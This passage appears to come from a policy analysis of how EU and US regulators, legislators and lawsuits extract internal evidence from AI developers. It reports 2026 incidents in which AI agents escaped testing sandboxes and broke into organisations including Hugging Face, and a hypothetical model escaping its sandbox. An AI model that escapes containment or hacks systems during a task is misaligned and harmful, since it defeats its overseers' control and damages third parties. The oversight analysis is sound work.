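Under competition law, the Commission has a similar power to request necessary information, and it used this power to demand internal Facebook documents that contained certain search terms. The EU's General Court rejected the company's challenge in 2023, in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission*. EU courts have not yet decided whether the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, and a developer might argue that requests under the Act should be narrower because it is built around prescribed documentation.

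Questioning employees is harder. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises certain AI systems, including those whose maker also built the underlying model. A chatbot on sale in Europe could fall into this group, but an unreleased model in an internal test probably would not. If officials wanted to know what the head of safety told the chief executive in an unrecorded phone call, they could ask the company to describe the call in writing, but the company's lawyers would probably draft the answer.

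### Model evaluations under Article 92

The Commission can examine the model itself under Article 92 when the information it has gathered is insufficient. According to Christoph, it can also do so after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. If it still wants access, it issues a formal decision.

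The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows such a decision to require, among other things, access to the source code, the model's weights and the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Evaluators may receive every level of access that employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. The company must not impose restrictions that seriously hinder their work.

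The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. A developer that could watch them would learn which weaknesses they were looking for and might fix only those. METR's published reviews describe no protection of this kind.

The Commission, rather than the developer, appoints any outside experts. It must consider whether they have had a contract with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. This would count against Accenture and might count against METR, which signs agreements with the companies it reviews. The rule makes sense, but few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked with a developer.

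An evaluation shows what a model can do at the time of the test. To understand an incident in July, officials need the July version of the model and the software that surrounded it, and the company may have since changed or deleted both. Even a perfect reconstruction would not show what managers knew, so the Commission would have to request documents under Article 91 to find that out.

Staff numbers also limit the AI Office. Shortly before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández, a journalist at Agence Europe, reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph also cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

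### The European requests of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In Anthropic's case, models had broken into three organisations during security tests. According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

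The Commission did not name the developers that received its requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. This saves work, but it may leave the Commission with binding answers from some companies and informal assurances from others.

OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

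ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), published on 9 November, reports a further round of questions, which Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, described to journalists in Lisbon. She said that the previous Friday the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. The companies had filed incident reports, she said, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

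Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the incidents to October. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports two requests to each company, so the difference in dates may reflect two rounds of questions. The replies arrived on 24 November.

The companies may still dispute whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts some research and testing before release, and several lawyers think this exemption protects the companies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risks during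 internal research. Whether the Act applies affects access to evidence as well as any fine, because a company has a better reason to withhold a test's logs if the Act does not cover that test.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision slipped. The Commission would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It needs formal proceedings to impose a fine, but it can demand documents or evaluate a model without them. If it reaches preliminary findings, the company gets at least 21 days to respond and can ask to see the file. Political pressure from the US could also slow the case. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July, and he regularly accuses it of singling out American companies.

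### The FTC's civil investigative demands

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express as *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* lists the subjects of the demands as security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

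Under the FTC Act, a commissioner must sign each demand, which must describe the conduct under investigation and the law the company may have broken. Demands are long partly because they define their terms, and a company's lawyers will read a vague term narrowly. If "safety incident" meant only what SB 53 calls a critical safety incident, a company could leave out a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

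The FTC's rules require the company's lawyers to meet FTC staff, normally within 14 days, to discuss whose files the company will search, for which dates and with which search terms. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and the FTC agrees to a search of 40 people's files. This spares both sides a great deal of irrelevant material, but the search will miss the decisive objection to a release if it came from an engineer outside the 40 and none of the 40 received it. FTC staff can widen the search later if a document mentions the engineer.

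A company that thinks a demand goes too far has 20 days, or less if the documents are due sooner, to ask the FTC to narrow or cancel it. The petition normally becomes public, which discourages companies that want to keep the investigation quiet. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. A company that disobeys the court's order can be held in contempt.

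Judges largely defer to the FTC when it demands documents. The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), which concerned an FTC order. The Supreme Court held that an agency's demand need only fall within its authority, be reasonably definite and seek relevant information. A company will therefore usually get further by negotiating with the FTC than by fighting the demand in court. Once the company has handed over its documents, someone must swear that it has produced everything the demand required. Destroying documents to obstruct the investigation is a crime.

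By late October the FTC had begun seeking testimony. UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives* reports that the agency confirmed it wanted to question Anthropic's executives but would not confirm the same for OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* adds that people at other, unnamed AI companies had received similar demands. They would testify to the FTC, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* mistakenly suggests they would testify before Congress. The FTC has announced no later step and has not accused Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law in this investigation.

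### Public claims and private knowledge

The FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. But a company needs a reasonable basis for any factual claim about its product when it makes the claim, and evidence of that basis is usually in its own files.

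This explains why the FTC asked for marketing materials and incident records in the same demand. Suppose the hypothetical company had advertised its model as "proven safe against misuse by hackers". The FTC could learn little from the advertisement alone, but the test log would show that one of two runs crossed the company's own threshold, and the chat thread would show that the head of safety knew this before the release. Together, the three documents would make a reasonable case for deception.

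The FTC's other option is to allege unfairness, which requires showing a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the agency has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable care of people's data. An internal warning that managers ignored would be good evidence of unfairness too. But OpenAI's agents attacked a company, Hugging Face, during a test, so the FTC would have to identify consumers who suffered as a result.

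Consumer law therefore gives the FTC more to use against a company that has published a great deal. Officials can check the dozens of claims in a detailed system card against the developer's files, but they have few claims to check when a developer publishes little, tests little and advertises its chatbot as "helpful". The FTC could pursue such a developer for unfairness, but only after finding an injury. To act before a disaster happens, a regulator would need a law that covers risk directly.

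### Studies under section 6(b)

The FTC can also demand information from companies it does not suspect of breaking the law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order them to file written reports so that it can study how an industry works. These orders are compulsory, as are civil investigative demands, which the FTC uses to investigate possible violations.

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their investments and partnerships within 45 days. Keith (2026) points out in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that this study was about competition, whereas the present investigation is about risks to consumers. In September 2025 the FTC began a second study, asking seven companies how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children (CoinGeek, *US FTC launches inquiry into AI chatbots acting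 as ‘companion’*).

In a 6(b) study, the FTC can put the same questions to every company, which makes the answers easier to compare. It could ask each developer how it defines an incident, who investigates incidents and how many it recorded last year. The answers would show whether a company with a low count had fewer incidents or merely counted fewer of them. But companies write most of this material for the FTC, with time to choose their words, and a study is slow. The FTC published its staff report on the 2024 partnerships a year after sending the orders.

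### Letters and subpoenas from legislators

Members of Congress often send companies long lists of questions with a deadline. A company can legally decline to answer, or answer only the questions it chooses. It may reply anyway because silence looks bad and those members may later vote on a law that affects it. Knowingly making false statements to a committee's investigation can be a crime, so the replies tend to be accurate but selective.

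Congressional committees have the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders, and many let their chair use it, but an individual member cannot otherwise issue one alone. The inquiry must serve a legitimate legislative purpose. If a company refuses to comply, the committee can ask the full House or Senate to hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also go to court to enforce the subpoena, but this can take many months. House subpoenas lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so one issued in December 2026 would expire on 3 January 2027 unless the next House renewed it.

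In 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand about its security practices and handling of personal data. The New York Times report calls it a "20-page letter", which can mislead, because OpenAI might have ignored a senator's questions but could not ignore the FTC's demand.

Congress has an advantage over the FTC because a committee can publish the documents it receives. A committee can also ask the FTC for material from an investigation, although the FTC must tell the company. Legislators usually have fewer technical staff than an agency. They may also choose to publish embarrassing documents, such as a joke in a chat thread, over a table of test results that would attract less attention at a hearing.

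### The limits of compulsion

An authority has to know what to ask for, and a request for incidents would miss any that the company had failed to notice. Virkkunen's remark that developers do not always know what their agents are doing suggests that this happens. Officials can first ask for lists of models, test runs and internal databases, then choose what to request from them. They can also ask what a company has told others, as the FTC did in its 2024 study when it requested information that companies had given to other governments on the same subjects. A similar request now could let the FTC compare the answers sent to EU and US authorities.

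A company can withhold documents protected by legal privilege. In an American investigation, it gives the agency a list of what it has withheld, and the agency can dispute an entry in court. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so emailing a test score to a lawyer does not make the score privileged. EU courts have applied privilege more narrowly in competition cases, protecting advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe but not from a company's own legal department. If they apply the same rule to the AI Act, OpenAI might have to give the Commission a memo from an in-house lawyer that it could withhold from the FTC.

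A company can also hand over too many documents, without doing anything wrong, if the request is broad. Suppose it produces 2 million documents, of which 100 are important. If all 40 of the AI Office's safety staff did nothing but read, at 400 documents a day each, they would need 125 working days. If search software found 90 per cent of the important documents and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, the staff would have about 20,000 documents to read, 90 of them important. They could finish in less than two days, but would not know which ten important documents the software had missed.

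The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes asking for the complete record of one case. The article is about firms that use AI to make decisions, such as ranking customer complaints, but its method would also suit AI developers. An official could choose one release and ask for every test run with its settings, the model version, the names of the people who reviewed the results and the reasons for any change. In the hypothetical release, the record should contain both runs and show that nobody recorded an approval for the shorter one.

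The article suggests a 72-hour deadline and treats failure to meet it as a sign of weak controls, not proof of misconduct. A short deadline also gives the company less time to tidy the record. Because the company still assembles the file, officials should choose the case themselves and check some of the contents against the original logs.

Most of what an authority obtains stays confidential. The FTC does not have to release material from its investigations under public records law, though it can use documents in a lawsuit. The European Commission must protect trade secrets, but it can make a company supply a redacted version with a short description of each passage removed. It can also publish information the company considers confidential if there is an overriding public interest, after giving the company a week to object. These rules are stricter than the arrangements between METR and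 Anthropic, because an official who has read the full text can reject a redaction. If either authority closes its inquiry without action, the public may never learn whether the files were reassuring or the law didn't apply.

### Demands to outside reviewers

Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC is also investigating METR. CBS News said in October that the agency planned to send demands to third-party organisations at a later date. METR holds a lot of material that would interest the agency: private reports on four developers, passages that companies removed from public documents, answers to its assurance checklist and notes of interviews with staff. METR's promises of confidentiality would not normally excuse it from complying with such a demand.

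Developers could share less with METR if they expect the FTC to read its files. They give METR access voluntarily, and their lawyers may advise them to answer fewer questions or to answer by phone. Employees who agreed to speak privately might also reconsider. Anthropic corrected its account of how training affected the chain of thought because METR asked for more detail, but a company worried about the FTC might not elaborate on its first answer.

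One reply is that the company gains little by keeping its documents from METR, because the FTC can demand the originals. The Supreme Court considered a similar worry in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), when the tax authorities wanted an accounting firm's working papers about a client. A lower court had protected the papers so that clients would remain candid with their auditors. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because an auditor who could not get enough information would have to refuse the client a clean report.

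But public companies must have their accounts audited, while no law yet requires a frontier developer to accept a review by METR, so a developer that dislikes the risk can decline the next one. The reply will be stronger in Illinois, where independent audits become compulsory in 2027, than it is for the voluntary reviews of 2026.

The FTC could do less damage by asking developers for their own documents and asking METR only for what developers are unlikely to have or volunteer. METR could say which requests companies refused and which findings they tried to have removed. It could also say how many companies began taking part in the Frontier Risk Report, and whether any withdrew after reading what METR had written about them.

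## Internal messages and sworn testimony from lawsuits

Lawsuits make public some internal documents that would stay confidential in an agency's files. In discovery, lawyers exchange documents and can take depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before the trial. A court order usually keeps most of this material confidential. The public sees a document when a lawyer attaches it to a filing or shows it to a jury and the judge does not seal it, so most of the documents that become public are ones a lawyer thought would help win the case.

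*Musk v. Altman* probably produced the fullest record of this kind about an AI developer. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a charity in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning the charity's purpose for profit. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Safety came up at the trial because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman had misled colleagues and could not be trusted with the charity's mission.

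### Two disputed releases

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. On 6 May the jury watched a recorded deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. Murati said that, as she understood it, this was not true. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

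Other testimony identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that Altman had released this model without a safety review. If Murati is right, Molo's version can be true only if the review came after the release. Molo also asked David Schizer, an expert on charities whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that his version was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is an opinion about governance and is not evidence that the conduct took place.

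The jury also heard that GPT-4 had been released in India through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, without the safety board's review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had already described the release to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then investigated and confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version of GPT-4 before the board had reviewed it.

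The Indian test took place in late 2022, about a year before GPT-4 Turbo. But according to some accounts of testimony by Tasha McCauley, a former director, Altman wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo before a launch in India. Either McCauley or the journalists probably merged two episodes. The board's minutes, with dates and model names, would settle this better than any witness could.

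### What OpenAI had told the public

In April 2023 OpenAI said in a statement on its approach to safety that it tested every new system rigorously and consulted outside experts before release, and that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it publicly. That October, Microsoft said in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit that the joint board reviewed the most capable models before their first release and had reviewed several, including GPT-4.

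The Indian test is hard to reconcile with either statement. Ordinary Bing users were using an early version of GPT-4 during the months when OpenAI was supposedly making the model safe for the public. OpenAI could reply that a small test is not a public release, and Microsoft that the board did review GPT-4 later. Both replies may be accurate, but a reader of the statements in 2023 would have concluded that nobody outside the companies and their testers had used GPT-4 before the board reviewed it.

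Murati's testimony is consistent with the published process if the model went through the board as she said. But it suggests that the process worked this time because one executive doubted what the chief executive had told her. Readers could not have learned that from OpenAI's publications. The company published a system card for GPT-4 but no separate one for GPT-4 Turbo, and a system card would not normally mention an argument about whether a review was necessary.

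OpenAI told the public that the board of its charity controlled the company, so the directors were supposed to be a check on Altman, but they depended on him for much of their information. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis now works for Musk and has four children with him, but a third director, Helen Toner, had made a similar complaint in a 2024 podcast. Toner also said there that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

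In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the directors had dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concern about product safety. The directors' testimony is compatible with this finding, since people who think their chief executive has misled them about a safety review can lose trust in him without believing that the product is dangerous. But the summary did not mention that safety reviews were among the subjects on which the directors felt misled.

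### Exhibits chosen by a rival

Musk had strong reasons to damage OpenAI. He owns a competing developer, xAI, which led a group that tried to buy OpenAI in February 2025, six months after he sued. *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that Musk wanted about $150 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's charity, and Altman's removal. His lawyers chose their exhibits and witnesses accordingly. One witness, the former safety employee Rosie Campbell, had already sought to file a supporting brief with 11 other former employees in 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

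Messages uncovered by an opponent in a lawsuit are still genuine, but the choice of exhibits distorts the reader's sense of the conduct, mainly of how common it was. If OpenAI had handled 30 releases properly and two badly, Musk's lawyers would have had every reason to focus on the two. An outsider would need the records of all 32 to calculate the failure rate.

OpenAI's lawyers could also choose evidence. They got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk also lost an attempt to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial. This weakened Musk's claim to be the champion of safety, but a rival's worse record is not evidence that OpenAI's safety board worked. Neither side had much reason to describe an ordinary review to the jury.

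Murati is also a rival, since she now runs her own AI company. But she had wanted Altman to stay in 2023, and she described her criticism as "completely management related", so a grudge is not the obvious explanation for her testimony. She spoke of a "misalignment" between Altman and Kwon, so Altman may have honestly misunderstood some legal advice. When asked a general question about whether he had misled people in business, Altman said, "I do not think so."

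A memo by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, appears to corroborate Murati's testimony, but it relies partly on evidence she supplied. In the 52-page memo, sent to the directors in 2023, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He acknowledged in a deposition in October 2025 that most of its screenshots had come from Murati. The memo has the advantage of predating Altman's dismissal, though Sutskever wrote it to persuade the directors to act. Murati's own records do not always help her either. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that they "mostly confuse her own story" about the dismissal.

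The best-known exhibit is an authentic contemporaneous record, but it is of little use to a regulator because it concerns a fight over who would run the company. While Altman was out of his job, he texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Fortune (2026) reports that the exchange inspired countless jokes online.

Press reports also introduce errors. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Murati accused Musk of "creating chaos" among executives, whereas Khaleej Times reports that she accused Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony much better. An official who wants to rely on a statement from a trial should get the transcript.

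### A verdict about a deadline

The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The jury was advisory, so she could have rejected its finding.

Because the case was decided on the deadline, the jurors never had to decide whether Altman had told Murati something false. OpenAI cannot fairly cite the verdict as proof that its safety reviews worked. A win for Musk would not have shown whether they worked either, because his claims were about what OpenAI owed to its charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyers had a chance to challenge Murati's sworn testimony, but no court has accepted or rejected it.

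### The tobacco files

Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the big American cigarette companies in August 1994. By the time they settled in May 1998, the companies had handed over about 35 million pages. They had also tried to withhold about 39,000 documents as privileged, but the judge ordered them to hand these over because privilege does not protect legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud.

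In 1954 the companies told Americans in a newspaper advertisement that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and they continued to dispute the link for decades. The Minnesota files include a 1958 report by British American Tobacco scientists who had toured companies and laboratories in North America. All but one of the people they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. An employee of one of those companies, Brown & Williamson, had written in 1978 that very few consumers knew it was addictive.

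The public first read the 1958 report forty years after it was written, and the Minnesota case accounted for less than four of those years. Smokers had been suing since the 1950s, but the companies could usually outspend them, and few claimants had the resources to demand and read millions of pages. A determined state government could obtain and read the documents much faster.

The settlement also required the companies to open the files to the public. Researchers outside the lawsuit could then read a damaging memo alongside the letters before and after it, and look for documents that contradicted it. The tobacco companies' own searches still limited what the archive contained, but readers did not have to rely on the few hundred pages a lawyer would show a jury. *Musk v. Altman* left no such public archive, but a state that settles with an AI developer could require one.

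### Meta's research on young users

In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit people's mental health. His company's researchers had written in a 2019 slide that Instagram, which the company also owns, made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The *Wall Street Journal* published this finding in September 2021, after a whistleblower copied the research.

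Facebook reasonably objected that the newspaper had been selective. The figure described girls who already had body-image problems, and on 11 of the 12 issues in one survey, more struggling teenage girls said that Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Such surveys also measure what teenagers believe about Instagram, which may differ from its actual effect.

Lawsuits later produced stronger evidence. In November 2025, Reuters reported on a newly public court filing by American school districts that described a Meta study called Project Mercury. In 2020, Meta had worked with the research firm Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. According to the school districts, it later told Congress that it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage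 girls. Meta replied that it had ended the study because the method was flawed and participants' answers might reflect earlier news about Facebook.

The worry about participants' expectations is legitimate, and the study was not specifically about teenagers. But Meta's staff argued about the result at the time, and one compared keeping it quiet to the behaviour of tobacco companies. Their messages are poor evidence of how much harm Facebook does, but much better evidence that people inside Meta thought the finding credible and that others chose not to pursue it.

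The slide became public through a leak after about two years, and Project Mercury became public through the courts after about five. By then several trials were close. In 2026 a New Mexico jury fined Meta $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew otherwise. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that a judge later added $567 million and that Meta agreed to a settlement with the states that could cost it up to $18 billion.

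### The states' cases against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state courts. Like New Mexico, they rely mainly on consumer protection law. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Florida brought a similar case in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports another by Texas.

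Records of the tests and of what managers said about them would greatly help the states win on the testing claim, but the states seem to have few so far. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints draw on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's own admissions about its agents. The states share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so an allegation repeated in all eight is no better as evidence than if it appeared in one.

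The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) shows how indirect the evidence can be. The state claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not established them itself. It cites a *New Yorker* article as evidence of Altman's character, and it quotes the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as evidence of the company's early interest in profit. The state took the diary quotations from news reports of the Musk trial, where journalists had chosen them from exhibits that a rival's lawyers had already selected.

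Private claimants have also used evidence from the same trial. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes Murati and Sutskever on Altman's honesty to support claims about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but both were describing events from 2023 or earlier. The complaint's other quotation, from an employee who said that colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", is more relevant because it is about that release. However, it came from a newspaper interview, and nobody has questioned the employee under oath.

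The states that sued Meta in 2023 had been investigating for about two years, so they could quote internal messages in their first complaint. By contrast, several states sent OpenAI a subpoena only in June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, and eight had sued by mid-October.

California has gone further into what happened inside the company but says that OpenAI obstructed it. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, the state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but did not give details of every incident. That number may be the most important internal fact from any of the state cases, and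 it came from the company's answer to investigators, not from an internal document. No court has tested the state's account or OpenAI's response, reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), that it has been open about the problem, has cooperated with the state and is being singled out for something every major AI laboratory faces.

Musk, a private citizen, therefore obtained text messages, a diary and depositions from OpenAI, while California's attorney general complains of getting blog posts. This is partly because Musk had more time. His case took nearly two years to reach trial, whereas California sued less than two months after serving its first subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in. Now that it has sued, California can also use discovery and ask a judge to intervene if OpenAI withholds material.

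The public may still have to wait to see internal messages. In the litigation against Meta, about two years passed between the states' complaint and the filing that described Project Mercury. At the same pace, OpenAI's internal messages about its 2026 decisions would become public in late 2028, unless the company settles first and the messages stay sealed.

### Using old evidence on new models

Lawsuits are most useful for showing what people knew, who objected and whether anyone departed from procedure. Testimony can recover a conversation that left no record. If Altman made his claim about the legal department aloud and nobody wrote it down, an order for documents would not have revealed it, but a lawyer could ask Murati about it under oath.

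Murati's deposition reached the jury about two and a half years after OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. It was too late for a regulator to delay the older model or ask for better safeguards, and the people and committees responsible for reviews had changed. The tobacco files stayed useful because cigarettes were much the same in 1998 as in 1958. An AI developer's files from three years ago describe products that few people still use, though they may still show how its managers behave under pressure.

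The evidence is weakest on technical risk. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about who had approved the model, and it would look much the same whether the model was harmless or extremely dangerous. To tell the difference, a regulator would need the tests the safety board saw, or new tests of the model.

A regulator can still use an old case to decide what to ask about a current model. After the Musk trial, it could sensibly start by asking any developer for a list of every model it had released or tested on the public, with the dates of first use and safety review. A company with good records could supply this in days. If a model was used before its review, officials would know to examine that release and could ask who had decided not to wait.

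## Why firms' written records are incomplete

Officials who ask why a company released a model before its safety review may find that nobody wrote the reason down, or that the message explaining it no longer exists. A company can fail to record a safety concern, or lose the record, at many points between an employee's first suspicion and a regulator's search, often without anyone meaning to hide it.

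Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical company suspects that its new model can get out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which the company tests it. The concern could disappear in any of these ways:

| What happens | Who decides | An innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs the test that would settle the matter | The test team, or the manager who sets its budget | The team has two weeks and a long list of other tests |
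| The engineer mentions the worry at lunch but doesn't write it down | The engineer | Talking is quicker |
| The engineer writes only that "isolation may merit another look" | The engineer, perhaps after company training | The engineer is unsure and doesn't want to accuse a colleague |
| The engineer copies in a company lawyer, and the company later claims privilege | The engineer, then the lawyers | The engineer wants to know whether the law requires a report |
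| Colleagues discuss the problem in a chat that deletes itself after a day | Whoever chose the default setting, and the users who leave it alone | Chats are full of private and trivial remarks |
| The company deletes the remaining emails after a year | The legal and IT departments | Old files cost money to store and can be stolen |
| A search for "escape" misses messages about a "leaky sandbox" | The lawyers on both sides, who agree the search terms | Neither side's lawyers knew that staff used the phrase |

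A regulator who finds no trace of the concern cannot tell which of these happened, or whether anyone was ever concerned.

### Tests that nobody runs

No company can run every test its engineers think of, so most gaps in testing come from ordinary choices about time. But managers may also avoid a test because a bad result could oblige the company to delay a release under its own safety framework, and might later help to prove that they knew of the danger. Without the test, they can truthfully say that they had no result showing a problem.

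In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at the tobacco company Philip Morris, found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to get nicotine, a sign that it is addictive. The company closed his laboratory in 1984. DeNoble told Congress in 1994 that managers had worried the research could hurt the company in lawsuits. By then Philip Morris could not stop him from describing the experiments, but it could have avoided creating this evidence by never hiring him.

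In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that people can count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. But this requires proof of what the managers believed, and managers who avoid a test so that they won't learn the result are unlikely to write that down. An official may do better to look for a test that appears in a plan but has no result, and ask who cancelled it.

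### Spoken worries and guarded language

If the engineer talks about the sandbox but writes nothing down, an authority can still ask people what they remember. In US lawsuits, one side can also require a company to send a witness who speaks for the whole company, and the company must prepare that witness with the information available to it. This doesn't always work. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI copyright cases, reports that in March Judge Ona Wang found that OpenAI's witness had not been "sufficiently or properly prepared". She also found that the lawyers' objections and the witness's answers had obstructed the questioning.

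A written warning may also be too vague to help. If an engineer writes that "isolation may merit another look", a reader cannot tell whether the engineer has found a minor fault or thinks the model has already escaped.

Google taught its employees to write cautiously because aggressive emails from Microsoft's executives had damaged that company's defence in an American competition case in the 1990s. It told them to avoid terms that competition lawyers use, such as "market" and "barriers to entry". The US government sued Google in 2020 over its dominance in online search, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. He wrote that Google had trained its staff "rather effectively" not to create bad evidence, and that this helped explain why the case contained few openly hostile messages like those in Microsoft's files.

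There is a reasonable case for such training, because employees sometimes exaggerate. A salesman who boasts that his company "dominates the market" has not done an economic analysis, and a court might take the boast too seriously. An engineer who calls a model "dangerous" after one strange result may also be exaggerating. But the remedy for exaggeration is to write down exactly what happened, and a list of forbidden words encourages people to write less.

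### Copying in a lawyer

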